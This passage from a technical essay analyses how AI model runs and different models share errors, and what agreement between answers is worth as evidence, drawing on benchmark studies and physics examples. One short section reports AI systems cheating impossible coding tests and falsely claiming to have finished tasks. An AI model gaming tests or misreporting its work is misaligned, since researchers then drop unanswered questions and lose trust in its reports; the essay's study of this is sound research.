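The Fermi experiment also violated the assumption by accident. Some models answered the questions several times, using one prompt on some passes and a revised prompt on others, and all members of a team had the same prompt. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the near-zero correlations after adjusting for differences between passes. When they subtracted only the average for each question, teammates' remainders correlated at up to 0.65. The runs had exchanged no information, and the correlation arose because the calculation treated runs with two different prompts as a single population.

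Pooling different models has the same effect. Suppose model A always gets a certain question right and model B always gets it wrong. In a population made up equally of runs from A and B, the difficulty of the question is 0.5, but the chance that two runs both fail depends on how someone picks them:

| How the two runs are picked | Both fail |
|---|---|
| Pick one model at random and run it twice | 50% |
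| Pick a model at random for each run | 25% |
| Run each model once | 0% |

Squaring the pooled difficulty gives 25%, which is right only in the second case. A researcher could be in the first case without knowing it, for instance if a company is testing two versions of its model and assigns each customer to one of them. The extra 25 percentage points in the first case are the variance of the failure probability across the models, as with the two wordings of a question discussed earlier.

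Salako derives the general case, in which several uncertain influences may affect two versions made by different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail on x) = θ_A(x)θ_B(x) + Cov(θ_A(x; E), θ_B(x; E)),

where E stands for the shared influences, and θ_A(x; E) is the difficulty of x for method A once their values are known. In one of Salako's examples, two teams have to test their programs on a prototype that may arrive late. A delay leaves both with less time for testing and makes both more likely to fail, so the covariance is positive even if the teams work in very different ways. Two AI systems that share a computing budget would be in a similar position if a busy day left both with less time to reason.

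When several runs read the same notes from an earlier session, a mistake in the notes can make every run fail. The notes link the runs just as the project manager's clarification linked the two teams in the earlier example.

If runs read one another's answers, their agreement soon stops being useful evidence. In a later part of the Fermi experiment, the members of each team saw their teammates' answers and revised their own twice. In teams of five, the spread of the answers fell by 93%, and for 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five members ended up with the same number on at least half the questions. But the average error of the team's combined answer fell only from 2.251 to 2.233 powers of ten. Runs that revised twice without seeing anyone else's answer improved at least as much, and their answers moved further apart. Agreement is therefore better evidence when the answers are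 recorded before the runs communicate.

### From one model to another

For separate runs of two different models, the Littlewood–Miller formula applies, so what matters is how similar the models' difficulty functions are.

In the Fermi experiment, the models made very similar errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič compared the average errors of every pair of models, question by question, and found a mean correlation of 0.827. Part of this correlation comes from a few questions with extreme answers, since the true values ranged from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. Methods that limit the influence of extreme values give 0.64 to 0.67. The models also shared a tendency to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. Removing this trend still leaves a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69, so the models share errors on particular questions as well.

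Changing the model helps somewhat. Errors correlated at 0.59 between single runs of different models, compared with 0.91 between two runs of the same model. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a similar gap on multiple-choice questions, with correlations of 0.42 between models of similar accuracy and 0.80 between runs of the best one. Combining three answers from different models was more accurate than combining three from the same model, by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

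That advantage disappears if the other models are much weaker. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, and none was significantly better than a team that used only the most accurate model.

Whether the models come from different companies seems to matter less. In the Fermi experiment, models from the same family had only slightly more similar errors than models from different families (0.833 against 0.825). Chen found a somewhat larger difference on a mixed set of questions (0.53 against 0.46). In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same options as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more often than it matched Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model from its own developer. Someone who switches to an equally good model from another company may therefore get less variety than they expect.

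### The same wrong answers

Models that get the same question wrong also tend to give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one with 71 models and the other with 349. For every pair of models, they looked only at the questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, the two wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the second, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

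These are matching rates (s) for runs of two different models, and they don't show how often both models fail.

The matching rate was higher for models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher for pairs of more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for those connections. Some pairs with no publicly known connection also matched often. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. These models are now old, but if the trend with accuracy continues, two strong systems that are both wrong will often give the same answer and so appear to confirm each other.

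The Colombian law benchmark, published in October 2026, covers newer models and has an even higher matching rate. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This helps explain why a vote of all 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%. Based on the models' individual scores, if the models had failed independently, a majority vote would have been right on at least 98% of the questions, and all 15 models would have been right on about three of the 305. In fact, all 15 were right on 95.

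The comparison with the best model is slightly biased against voting, because the pool included models that scored below 60%. The vote did beat the models' average score of 75%.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly. The benchmark paper takes this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it is weak evidence, because each question had four options and 15 models guessing at random would include at least one correct guess on 98.7% of questions. The best model's score is much better evidence of knowledge.

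### When every model is wrong

The questions that every model gets wrong matter most to anyone who relies on a pool of models, because neither a vote nor a program that picks which model to trust can give a correct answer that none of the models produced. If all the models are wrong on 5% of questions, any method that chooses among their answers is right at most 95% of the time.

People who combine models usually look at how strongly the errors of each pair correlate. Chen points out that pairwise figures can't reveal the all-wrong rate in a pool of three or more. Here is Chen's example written out for three models, A, B and C, and four equally common questions:

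| Question | Wrong in the first pool | Wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | nobody | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on half the questions and each pair is wrong together on a quarter, as the product rule predicts. Checking only the pairs would therefore show no correlation in either pool. But all the models in the second pool are wrong together on a quarter of the questions, which never happens in the first. A majority vote nevertheless does better in the second pool, where it fails on one question in four, than in the first, where it fails on three in four.

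Chen then measured the all-wrong rate on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, with 67 models from 21 providers. Every model was wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that all of them attempted, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%).

The model that Turkmen and colleagues use, in which a common part and a private part make up each system's score, predicts a much lower rate. Chen fitted a model of this kind to the pairwise correlations and got 2.1%. Giving each pair its own correlation raised the prediction only to 2.3%. For two models the prediction was accurate, but the gap widened as the pool grew. Chen's explanation is that some share π of the questions defeats every model. If each model fails on the remaining questions with probability α, independently of the rest, the all-wrong rate for m models is

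π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

The second term shrinks towards zero as the pool grows, while π stays the same. In the Eckhardt–Lee model, this corresponds to a group of questions with a difficulty of exactly 1. Turkmen and colleagues' model has no such group, since each system has some chance of being right on each question.

### Errors in the answer key

A question can also have a difficulty of 1 because its answer key is wrong. Every correct answer then counts as a failure, and a bigger or better pool of models makes no difference.

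Even a few mistakes in the answer key can make independent systems look strongly dependent. Suppose a system fails on 1% of runs, whatever the question, so the product rule holds exactly, but the key is wrong on 2% of questions. The measured error rate is about 3%, and two runs appear to fail together on about 2% of questions. The product rule predicts 0.09% from the measured error rate, too low by a factor of about 23. Two thirds of the apparent failures are correct answers, and that fraction grows as the system improves.

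Wrong answer keys could also explain part of what Kim and colleagues found about accurate models. If two accurate models give the right answer to a question whose key is wrong, the leaderboard records two identical mistakes.

Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for wrong answer keys in the Fermi questions. They flagged 29 of the 529 questions, on which the models roughly agreed with one another but differed from the official answer by a factor of about 30 or more. Four of these had true values that could be looked up, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. But a misconception shared by all the models would also cause a question to be flagged, so the test can't distinguish wrong answer keys from shared errors without outside information. The distinction matters little here, because removing all 29 questions reduced the models' average shared error by only 5.3%.

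Of the five legal questions that all 15 models got wrong, one required a document that the models did not have, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal doctrine is divided. On the other two, according to the benchmark's paper, the models may have overlooked the options "both" and "none" and chosen a more specific answer. Only these two look like plain mistakes, which would make the real all-wrong rate about 0.7% instead of 1.6%.

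Using another model's answers as the key causes the opposite problem. Kim and colleagues found that this inflates the scores of less accurate models, because mistakes they share with the model that supplied the key count as correct. Questions that the systems get wrong together therefore seem easier than they are.

### Seventeen mathematics problems

There are good reasons to doubt that all 17 problems missed by every one of Chen's 67 models were too hard for them. The best model scored 83.6%, which is low for 2026. In Loo's experiment a year earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 98% of the competition mathematics problems right in a single run.

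The score is low partly because Chen left out models designed to reason at length, to make answers easier to grade automatically. Adding a model to a pool cannot raise the all-wrong rate, and the excluded models were the most likely to solve the remaining problems. The 5.2% all-wrong rate is therefore probably too high for the best systems available, even if the grading was perfect.

The grading may contain errors, because a program compared each final answer with the key, and such a program can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form. An earlier version of Chen's grading program had changed one model's score by 26 percentage points and the average model's by about five, so Chen regraded everything. For a set of programming problems, Chen kept only those where the grader accepted a known correct solution. This removed 77 of the 140 candidates, mostly because they had no suitable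 solution to test. Chen reports no similar check of the 17 mathematics problems.

A few faulty problems could change the conclusion. Chen's fitted model predicts that all the AI models would fail on 2.1% of the 330 problems, or about seven, whereas the observed number was 17, or 5.2%. Ten wrong answer keys or grading errors would account for the whole gap, though the number needed is probably somewhat higher, because removing those problems would also lower the correlations and the prediction. Ten problems are 3% of the set, a smaller share than Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged in theirs. A mathematician could check the 17 competition problems by hand, and until someone does, 5.2% is better read as an upper estimate of how often these models were all really wrong.

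Faulty grading is unlikely to explain every case, though. All 18 models tested still failed on five of the 63 programming problems that passed Chen's check.

Chen also gave models the same graduate-level science questions in two formats. With multiple-choice options, at least one of 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Without the options, 18 models all failed on 10 of the 79 questions for which Chen had complete results, or 12.7%. Guessing probably accounts for much of the difference. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, they would all miss the right one about once in three million questions, so at least one model in a large pool will almost always pick the right option, even if none can work out the answer.

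Research questions rarely come with a list of options, so the second format is more relevant, but it is harder to grade. Chen used five language models as judges and counted an answer as correct if most of them accepted it. The all-wrong rate would have fallen to 3.8% if one judge's approval had been enough, and risen to 24.1% if all five had needed to approve.

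## What do the models predict for the hardest research questions?

A second derivation helps least on hard questions, which is where people usually ask for one. An average error rate won't show this if most of the questions included in it are easy.

### A worked example with assumed numbers

Suppose an AI system fails 2% of the time on nine questions in ten and 80% of the time on the tenth. These figures are assumptions that keep the arithmetic simple, as are those in the later variations on this example, and none is an estimate for a real system. One run fails with probability

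0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.098,

and two runs both fail with probability

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064.

The product rule gives a joint failure rate of 0.098², or about 1%, which is too low by a factor of nearly seven. More than 99% of joint failures occur on the hard tenth of questions, because two runs both fail on only one in 2,500 easy questions.

The second run cuts the overall failure rate by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.4%, but the reduction is much larger on easy questions than on hard ones. On an easy question, the rate drops from 2% to 0.04%, a factor of 50. On a hard one, it drops from 80% to 64%, a reduction of one fifth.

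### Counting important questions more heavily

Some mistakes cost more than others. Let w(x) be the cost of a mistake on question x. If a researcher is misled only when both runs fail, the expected cost is

Σ Q(x) w(x) θ(x)².

Dividing by the average cost w̄ = Σ Q(x) w(x) turns this into

Σ Q\*(x) θ(x)², where Q\*(x) = Q(x) w(x) / w̄.

The new weights Q\* add up to 1, so this is the Eckhardt–Lee formula with a different question profile. Caring ten times as much about a question has the same effect as meeting it ten times as often.

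If the hard questions in the example matter ten times as much as the easy ones, they make up 53% of the weighted profile instead of 10%. The table shows this profile along with several others:

| Share of hard questions | One run fails | Both fail | Product rule | Second fails, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 2% |
| 1% | 2.8% | 0.7% | 0.08% | 24% |
| 10% | 9.8% | 6.4% | 1.0% | 66% |
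| 53% | 43% | 34% | 19% | 78% |
| 100% | 80% | 64% | 64% | 80% |

Measuring the joint failure rate directly avoids the product rule, but the result still depends on the profile. On a benchmark with 1% hard questions, a system's runs would fail together 0.7% of the time. On the weighted profile, the same system's runs fail together 34% of the time, about 50 times as often.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, the most important questions are also among the hardest to answer correctly. Nobody can safely put a possibly dangerous system in charge of something important to see whether it misbehaves. Researchers therefore measure substitutes, such as the system's honesty in tests, and have to judge how much these reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Such judgements have no clear standard of correctness, and people can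 be systematically wrong about them.

Mistakes on the hardest questions are also harder to undo. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected the mistake. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. In the formula, w(x) is large on the same questions where θ(x) is likely to be large.

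### Open questions have already defeated someone

People soon answer the easy questions, so the ones that remain open are harder than average, even if nobody set out to choose hard ones.

In the example, a failed run is 40 times as likely on a hard question as on an easy one (0.8 against 0.02), so each known failure multiplies the odds that the question is hard by 40:

| Known failures so far | Chance that the question is hard | Next run fails |
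|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.8% |
| One | 82% | 66% |
| Two | 99% | 80% |

Selecting hard questions also changes the profile. Selecting questions that one run failed multiplies each question's weight by θ(x), and selecting those that two runs both failed multiplies it by θ(x)².

The effect is this strong only if the earlier attempts came from the same system, or from one with a similar difficulty function. Suppose mathematicians fail on 50% of the questions that are easy for the AI system and 80% of those that are hard for it. One failed human attempt then raises the chance that the question is hard for the system only from 10% to 15%. A problem that has been open for decades may therefore still be easy for a new AI system. A failure by last month's version of that system is probably stronger evidence that the problem will be hard for it.

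The calculation also requires somebody to notice the failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which AI systems faced impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished the task. If a researcher believes such a claim about an open question, they will take it off the list even though it hasn't been answered.

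### Independent failures can still be frequent

Suppose every question had a difficulty of 0.8. Since difficulty would not vary, the runs would fail independently by Eckhardt and Lee's theorem, and the product rule would be correct. Both runs would still fail 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8).

Ten runs would all fail 11% of the time, and it would take 14 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one correct answer. Someone would then have to pick out a correct answer from the 14, about 11 of which would be wrong. A majority vote would be wrong more often than a single run, since the difficulty is above one half.

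For a known hard question, multiplying is correct if the researcher uses the failure probabilities for that question. Here, 0.8 times 0.8 gives the right probability that both fail. Using the average failure probability of 0.098 instead gives a figure 67 times too small.

Data from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025, show how large this mistake can be. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate computer science course by asking the models each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

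Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used these data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* to calculate how often the most common of the 50 answers should be wrong. They first assumed that every question had the same average accuracy and that wrong answers were spread evenly over the options. For three of the four sets of GPQA results they examined, these assumptions predicted a wrong consensus at most 0.6% of the time. The observed rates were between 42% and 60%.

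They then gave each question its own probability for each answer, estimated from other batches of 50, and again drew the answers independently. This reproduced 81–93% of the agreement found in batches with a wrong consensus on GPQA, and 59–78% on AIME. With five newer open-weight models, it reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both sets. The newer models ran under a fixed procedure, whereas the course participants had written their own prompts. Pooling those prompts may explain the remaining agreement in the GPT-4.1 data, as it did in the Fermi-question experiment, but Zhang and colleagues could not separate the effect of the procedure from that of the models.

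### What agreement is worth

The discussion so far has covered only failures, but a researcher sees answers and has to decide whether to believe them. Littlewood and colleagues trace the appeal of diverse software to the familiar experience of trusting a complicated calculation more when a colleague has separately reached the same result. How much more people should trust it depends on the difficulty θ and the matching rate s.

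Two runs are both right with probability (1 − θ)², and they then agree. They are both wrong with probability θ², and agree in a fraction s of those cases. If one is right and the other wrong, they disagree. Therefore

P(right | two runs agree) = (1 − θ)² / ((1 − θ)² + sθ²).

| Difficulty θ | One run is right | Two agree, s = 0.05 | Two agree, s = 0.5 | Two agree, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
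| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

On a question with a difficulty of 0.1, agreement between two runs is excellent evidence that their answer is right, whatever the matching rate. At a difficulty of 0.8, the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the matching rate, s. When s = 0.5, an answer that two runs agree on is less likely to be right than the answer of a single run.

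To see why, compare the odds before and after. A single run is right with odds of (1 − θ)/θ, and agreement multiplies those odds by

(1 − θ) / (sθ).

Agreement between two runs makes their answer more likely to be right only if s, the chance that two wrong runs match, is below (1 − θ)/θ, where θ is the chance that a run is wrong. For θ = 0.8 the limit is 1/4. If wrong runs match more often than that, agreement makes the answer less likely to be right. The agreed answer is more likely right than wrong only if s is below ((1 − θ)/θ)², which is 1/16 for the same θ.

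For two different systems, (1 − θ_A)(1 − θ_B) replaces (1 − θ)², and θ_Aθ_B replaces θ².

In the profile with one hard question in ten, if s = 0.5 throughout, 96% of the answers on which two runs agree are right, but on the hard questions only 11% are. A researcher who tested the method on a representative set of questions with known answers would measure 96%, and could easily apply that figure to a hard open problem. The figure drops to 44% for questions that one run of the system has already failed to answer correctly, and to 12% after two failures.

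On 77% of GPT-4.1's GPQA results, at least 80% of its 50 answers were the same. Ding found that the majority answer was right on 52% of these results. It was right on 48% of all the results, so this much agreement raised the chance of a correct answer by only four percentage points. Newer systems get far more of these questions right, but there will be other questions that they get right about half the time.

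### When several runs agree

Two matching answers are weaker evidence than five, but how much weaker depends on how the wrong answers are distributed as well as on s. Suppose θ = 0.8 and s = 0.05. The wrong runs might be spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, each of which turns up in 4% of all runs. Or one tempting wrong answer might turn up in 18% of all runs, while the other wrong answers never repeat. In both cases, when two runs agree, their answer is right 56% of the time. When five runs agree, their answer is right 99% of the time in the first case and 64% in the second.

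If runs give the tempting answer more often than the correct one, agreement among more runs makes an answer less likely to be correct. When s = 0.5 comes from a single tempting answer, runs give that answer 57% of the time and the correct one 20% of the time. An answer that five runs agree on is then correct about once in 180 times.

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested 38 models. For groups of five that were all wrong, they used the other models' mistakes to estimate the chance that all five would give the same wrong answer. The estimate averaged about 89% on WorldSense, a synthetic reasoning benchmark, and between 1% and 78% on eight others. Unanimity among five models can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the kind of question.

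### When wrong answers match

The matching rate, s, is the sum of the squares of the wrong answers' shares. If m wrong answers are equally common, s = 1/m, and if some are more common than others, s is higher. With an answer key, a researcher can estimate s as the fraction of all pairs of wrong runs that match. The estimate has to come from hard questions. In the example, easy questions supply less than 1% of the joint failures, so how often their wrong answers match hardly affects the result.

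A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so s = 1. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied this case by having 15 models judge whether claims were true or false. For some pairs of models, up to 37% of the claims that both accepted were false.

Also asking about the opposite claim can reveal some of these errors without an answer key. If both models accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that it is larger, they must share a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. In the remaining cases, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its answers were consistent and the check could not distinguish them from correct answers.

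More options lower the matching rate, but by less than one might expect. Tieman and Markou found that two models' wrong answers coincided up to 3.2 times as often as they would if wrong answers were spread evenly over the options. The 87% matching rate on the Colombian law benchmark, which has three wrong options per question, is about 2.6 times what an even spread would give. Ding shuffled the options in GPQA questions and found that part of the models' agreement came from a tendency, unrelated to the subject, to choose options in certain positions in the list.

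Wrong answers should match much less often when the correct answer is a long exact expression or a large number, because there are many ways to get it wrong. In all six combinations of model and prompt that Ding tested, agreement was a better guide to correctness on AIME, where each question has a thousand possible answers, than on GPQA, where each has four. The two sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of possible answers.

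If most runs start from the same wrong formula and then calculate correctly, they will arrive at the same wrong expression, however long it is. Misconceptions that appear in many textbooks or papers are likely to have this effect on AI systems trained on those texts.

Physicists have seen both a high and a low matching rate in a single result. The muon, a heavier relative of the electron, is slightly more magnetic than the simplest theory predicts, and physicists calculate the difference by adding many small contributions. One of them comes from photons that scatter off each other through a particle called a pion. According to *Comment on the Pion Pole Part of the Light-by-Light Contribution*, one collaboration calculated this contribution twice independently and compared the results. Later work confirmed its size but found the opposite sign.

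Another group had made the same mistake. *Comment on the sign of the pseudoscalar pole contribution* corrects that group's result and notes that others had obtained the negative value independently. *Theoretical status of the muon g-2* reports corrections to both full evaluations of the wider effect. The separate calculations had agreed on the right magnitude but the wrong sign, which, unlike the magnitude, could be wrong in only one way.

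Agreement on a sign is still good evidence if each calculation independently gets it wrong only 10% of the time, since two that agree are then right about 99% of the time. One famous mistake can't show how often physicists share sign errors. But it does suggest a simple precaution for AI research, which is to ask each run for a full expression or a number as well as a verdict. Two runs are much more likely to agree by accident that an effect is positive than to agree by accident on a formula for its size.

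Choosing models that differ from one another can lower the matching rate a little. Tieman and Markou selected groups of five models whose answers to unrelated prompts shared little structure, which they measured by how well a file-compression program could shrink the answers together. Under majority voting, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, while other equally capable groups gave 12.7.

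### Results that are partly right

Eckhardt and Lee's model treats every output as right or wrong, whereas a research result may be right in outline and wrong in a detail. The model can still be applied if we decide what counts as a failure, but the difficulty then depends on that decision. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also includes 11,055 written answers from its 15 models, each scored from 0 to 1 on how well it matches an expert's answer. The models failed 39% of the time if a score below 0.3 counts as a failure, and 94% of the time if an answer has to score above 0.7 to pass. The failure rate for the same models and questions can therefore be below or above one half, depending on how good an answer has to be.

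The choice can also change whether consistency is a good sign. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on 200 tasks and classed 36 tasks as hard because fewer than 40% of all runs on each had succeeded. In 61 cases, a model took nearly the same steps every time on a hard task, and in 52 of those cases (85%) it was mostly wrong. Much of this follows from how the tasks were sorted, since most runs on hard tasks were wrong by definition.

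Among the hard tasks, three of the four models were right four to six percentage points less often when they behaved consistently. Under a more lenient rule, which accepted answers that shared enough words with the correct one, all four models were right more often when they behaved consistently, by 9 to 16 points. With only 36 hard tasks, these differences are uncertain, but the direction of the change fits the agreement formula, because a more lenient rule lowers θ and agreement is better evidence when θ is low.

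For numerical estimates, no cut-off is necessary, and the size of the error shared by all runs replaces difficulty, as in the experiment with Fermi questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies this approach to forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. If the three models' errors are about equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 8%. With a correlation of 0.2, which the paper describes as typical of human forecasters, the reduction would be 32%.

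Some of the correlation probably comes from the events rather than the models. If three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads and it lands heads, they all have the same error, although none of them made a mistake. The comparison with human forecasters is fair only if the humans faced equally unpredictable events.

### Questions that depend on one another

A researcher normally has one particular question and did not draw it at random. This is a minor problem, because the profile can describe the range of questions that look the same to the researcher. Eckhardt and Lee also assume that inputs arrive independently and that the profile stays the same over time. These assumptions are less realistic for research, where one result often builds on another and a project may consist entirely of hard questions.

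Suppose a project needs ten results, and the researcher runs the system twice for each. In the example, both runs fail on 6.4% of questions, so projects average 0.64 joint failures. If the ten questions are drawn independently from the profile, both runs fail on at least one question in 49% of projects. If each project instead contains only easy questions or only hard ones, this happens in about 10% of projects.

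The average number of joint failures is the same in both cases, but in the second they are concentrated in a few hard projects, where both runs typically fail on more than six of the ten results. A laboratory could complete many projects on easy questions successfully and still have no reason to expect success on its first hard one.

### Derivations with many steps

The models give a whole derivation a single difficulty, although a research result may take hundreds of steps. This is enough to calculate how often two derivations both fail, but not how strongly their agreement supports the result, because that depends on which steps the errors occur in.

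Two hypothetical questions both have a difficulty of 0.8. The first takes 160 routine steps, each of which has a 1% chance of going wrong and can go wrong in only one way. The second has one hard step, where 80% of runs make the same mistake, and everything else is easy. In both questions, any slip changes the final answer.

| | 160 routine steps | One hard step |
|---|---|---|
| One run fails | 80% | 80% |
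| Two runs both fail | 64% | 64% |
| Matching rate s | 0.001 | 1 |
| Agreed answer is right | 98% | 6% |

On the long routine calculation, two runs rarely agree, but when they do, they are almost certainly right. On the question with one hard step, they agree 68% of the time and are nearly always wrong. Repeating a derivation is therefore a good way to catch careless slips, even frequent ones, but it is unreliable for catching errors in a step that the system doesn't understand.

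A calculation of the electron's magnetism is a real example of the first kind. It requires 12,672 diagrams, each representing a separate and often difficult integral. According to *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2025), until recently only the relatively simple ones had been independently cross-checked. Because the answer is a long number, the error was easy to see when a second group calculated the total for about half of the diagrams. Its result differed from the first group's by about five standard deviations, far more than chance would explain.

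The source of the discrepancy was harder to find. Aoyama, Hayakawa and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of the tenth-Order QED contribution to the anomalous magnetic moment*, found no significant difference in any single diagram. But in 98 diagrams with a common structure, the small differences were not random and added up to the discrepancy. If 98 equally uncertain terms are each off by half a standard deviation in the same direction, their sum is off by about five of its own standard deviations. Recalculating those diagrams more precisely removed the disagreement. Comparing two derivations step by step can therefore miss an error that is visible in the final result.

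### Better systems and harder questions

If difficulty falls as AI systems improve, the problem may go away for a fixed question. With s = 0.5, lowering the difficulty from 0.8 to 0.1 raises the chance that an agreed answer is right from 11% to 99%, which no number of extra runs of the old system could achieve. Someone with one important question and no urgent deadline may do better to wait for the next system.

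But researchers rarely keep asking the same questions. Suppose a new system makes the hardest tenth of questions easy, and researchers replace them with more ambitious ones that it gets wrong 80% of the time. The difficulty profile and the joint failure rate then return to what they were before. Debugging has a similar effect on programs, because it removes the conspicuous faults first. In a study of large IBM systems cited by Littlewood and colleagues, a third of the faults discovered were so rare that each would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years.

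The matching rate may also rise as systems improve, as Kim and colleagues' leaderboard data suggested. Ding found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than its smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, on 48 GPQA questions, but no more accurate. Each model's majority answer was correct on 48% of the questions. At least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed with each other on 81% of the questions, compared with 63% for GPT-4.1 mini.

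A rise in the matching rate s can cancel the benefit of a fall in the difficulty θ. If a new system lowers θ on some question from 0.5 to 0.4 but raises s from 0.3 to 0.8, the chance that an agreed answer is right falls slightly, from 77% to 74%. Its runs would also agree on 49% of attempts instead of 33%, so a researcher who judged the new system by how often it agreed with itself would see a large improvement.

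## Can hard questions be recognised before the answers are known?

The value of a second or third derivation depends on the question's difficulty, θ. A researcher with an answer key can estimate θ by counting wrong runs. An open question has no key, so the researcher has to judge its difficulty from the answers themselves or from how the system has done on similar work.

### What the spread of answers shows

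Scattered answers put a lower limit on a question's difficulty. If a question has one correct answer and the most common answer appears in 6 of 20 runs, at least 14 of the runs are wrong. The difficulty is probably about 0.7 or higher. It could be 1, because all 20 answers may be wrong.

Agreement sets no such limit:

| Answers from 20 runs | Difficulty that would fit |
|---|---|
| All the same | Close to 0, or close to 1 |
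| 14 of one and 6 of another | About 0.3, about 0.7, or close to 1 |
| 6 of the most common, the rest scattered | About 0.7 or higher |

More runs would measure the share giving each answer more precisely, but they wouldn't show which answer is correct. If all the runs agree, the chance that they are all making the same mistake depends on how often the system makes such mistakes on similar questions. That rate has to be measured on questions with known answers.

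Scatter in the answers can also make an easy question look hard, if two runs write the same formula differently and a program compares the two versions as text.

For numerical estimates, the spread of a model's answers can be much too narrow to serve as a margin of error. In the experiment with Fermi questions, differences between runs on the same question made up only about 9% of the variation in error for the median model. The standard deviation of the answers to a question was therefore about 31% of the standard deviation of the errors, so a margin based on the spread would have been about three times too narrow. Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried to correct the models' estimates with a straight-line adjustment learned from questions with known answers. The adjustment removed the overall tendency to guess too high but left the errors on particular questions unchanged.

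### Claims and their opposites

Asking about a claim and its opposite can expose some of the mistakes that agreement hides. Gorbett and colleagues, whose 15 models judged whether claims were true or false, call it *false agreement* when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate of false agreement is

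FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term comes from the product rule. The second is a covariance, which in the Littlewood–Miller model comes from claims that are hard for both AI models. But calculating p₁, p₂ or ρ requires knowing which claims are false.

Pairing each claim with its opposite avoids this problem. Exactly one claim in each pair is false, so if both models accept both claims, they agree on a false one. The share of pairs on which this happens, the *consistency floor*, is therefore a lower bound on the share with false agreement.

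Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is 10%, and the floor is 6%. An observer without an answer key can count the 6 contradictions but can't identify the other 4 shared mistakes.

The real floors were often much lower than the true rates. On three of the datasets, after a correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The corresponding floors were only 2% to 11%.

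A researcher could apply the same check to an open question, but somebody has to write the opposite claim correctly. The opposite of "the effect is positive" is "the effect is zero or negative". If the second claim were just "the effect is negative", both claims would be false if the effect was zero, and the calculation would not be valid.

### Why consistent mistakes escape

Gorbett and colleagues call it a *flip* when a model accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite. The model's answers are still consistent with each other. Suppose two models both accept claim A and reject its opposite. They are both right if A is true, and have both flipped if A is false. Their answers are the same in either case, so no statistic calculated from the answers alone can show how common shared flips are. Estimating that would require an outside assumption about which claims are true.

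The models' answers don't give a useful upper limit on false agreement either. The limit assumes the worst case, in which every claim that both models accept is false. It was between 71% and 94% of pairs, depending on the dataset, while the typical rate of false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

The check also becomes less useful as models become more consistent. Gorbett and colleagues also tested *linear probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a claim is true. They trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers. On three datasets, between 23% and 73% of the probes' false agreements were shared flips. For the models' own answers, before any correction for yes-bias, the figure was at most 5%.

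Using probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims. Almost all of the reduction came from better accuracy. The product-rule term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. So a system that never contradicts itself may have stopped making mistakes or started making them consistently.

### Other model families and trained detectors

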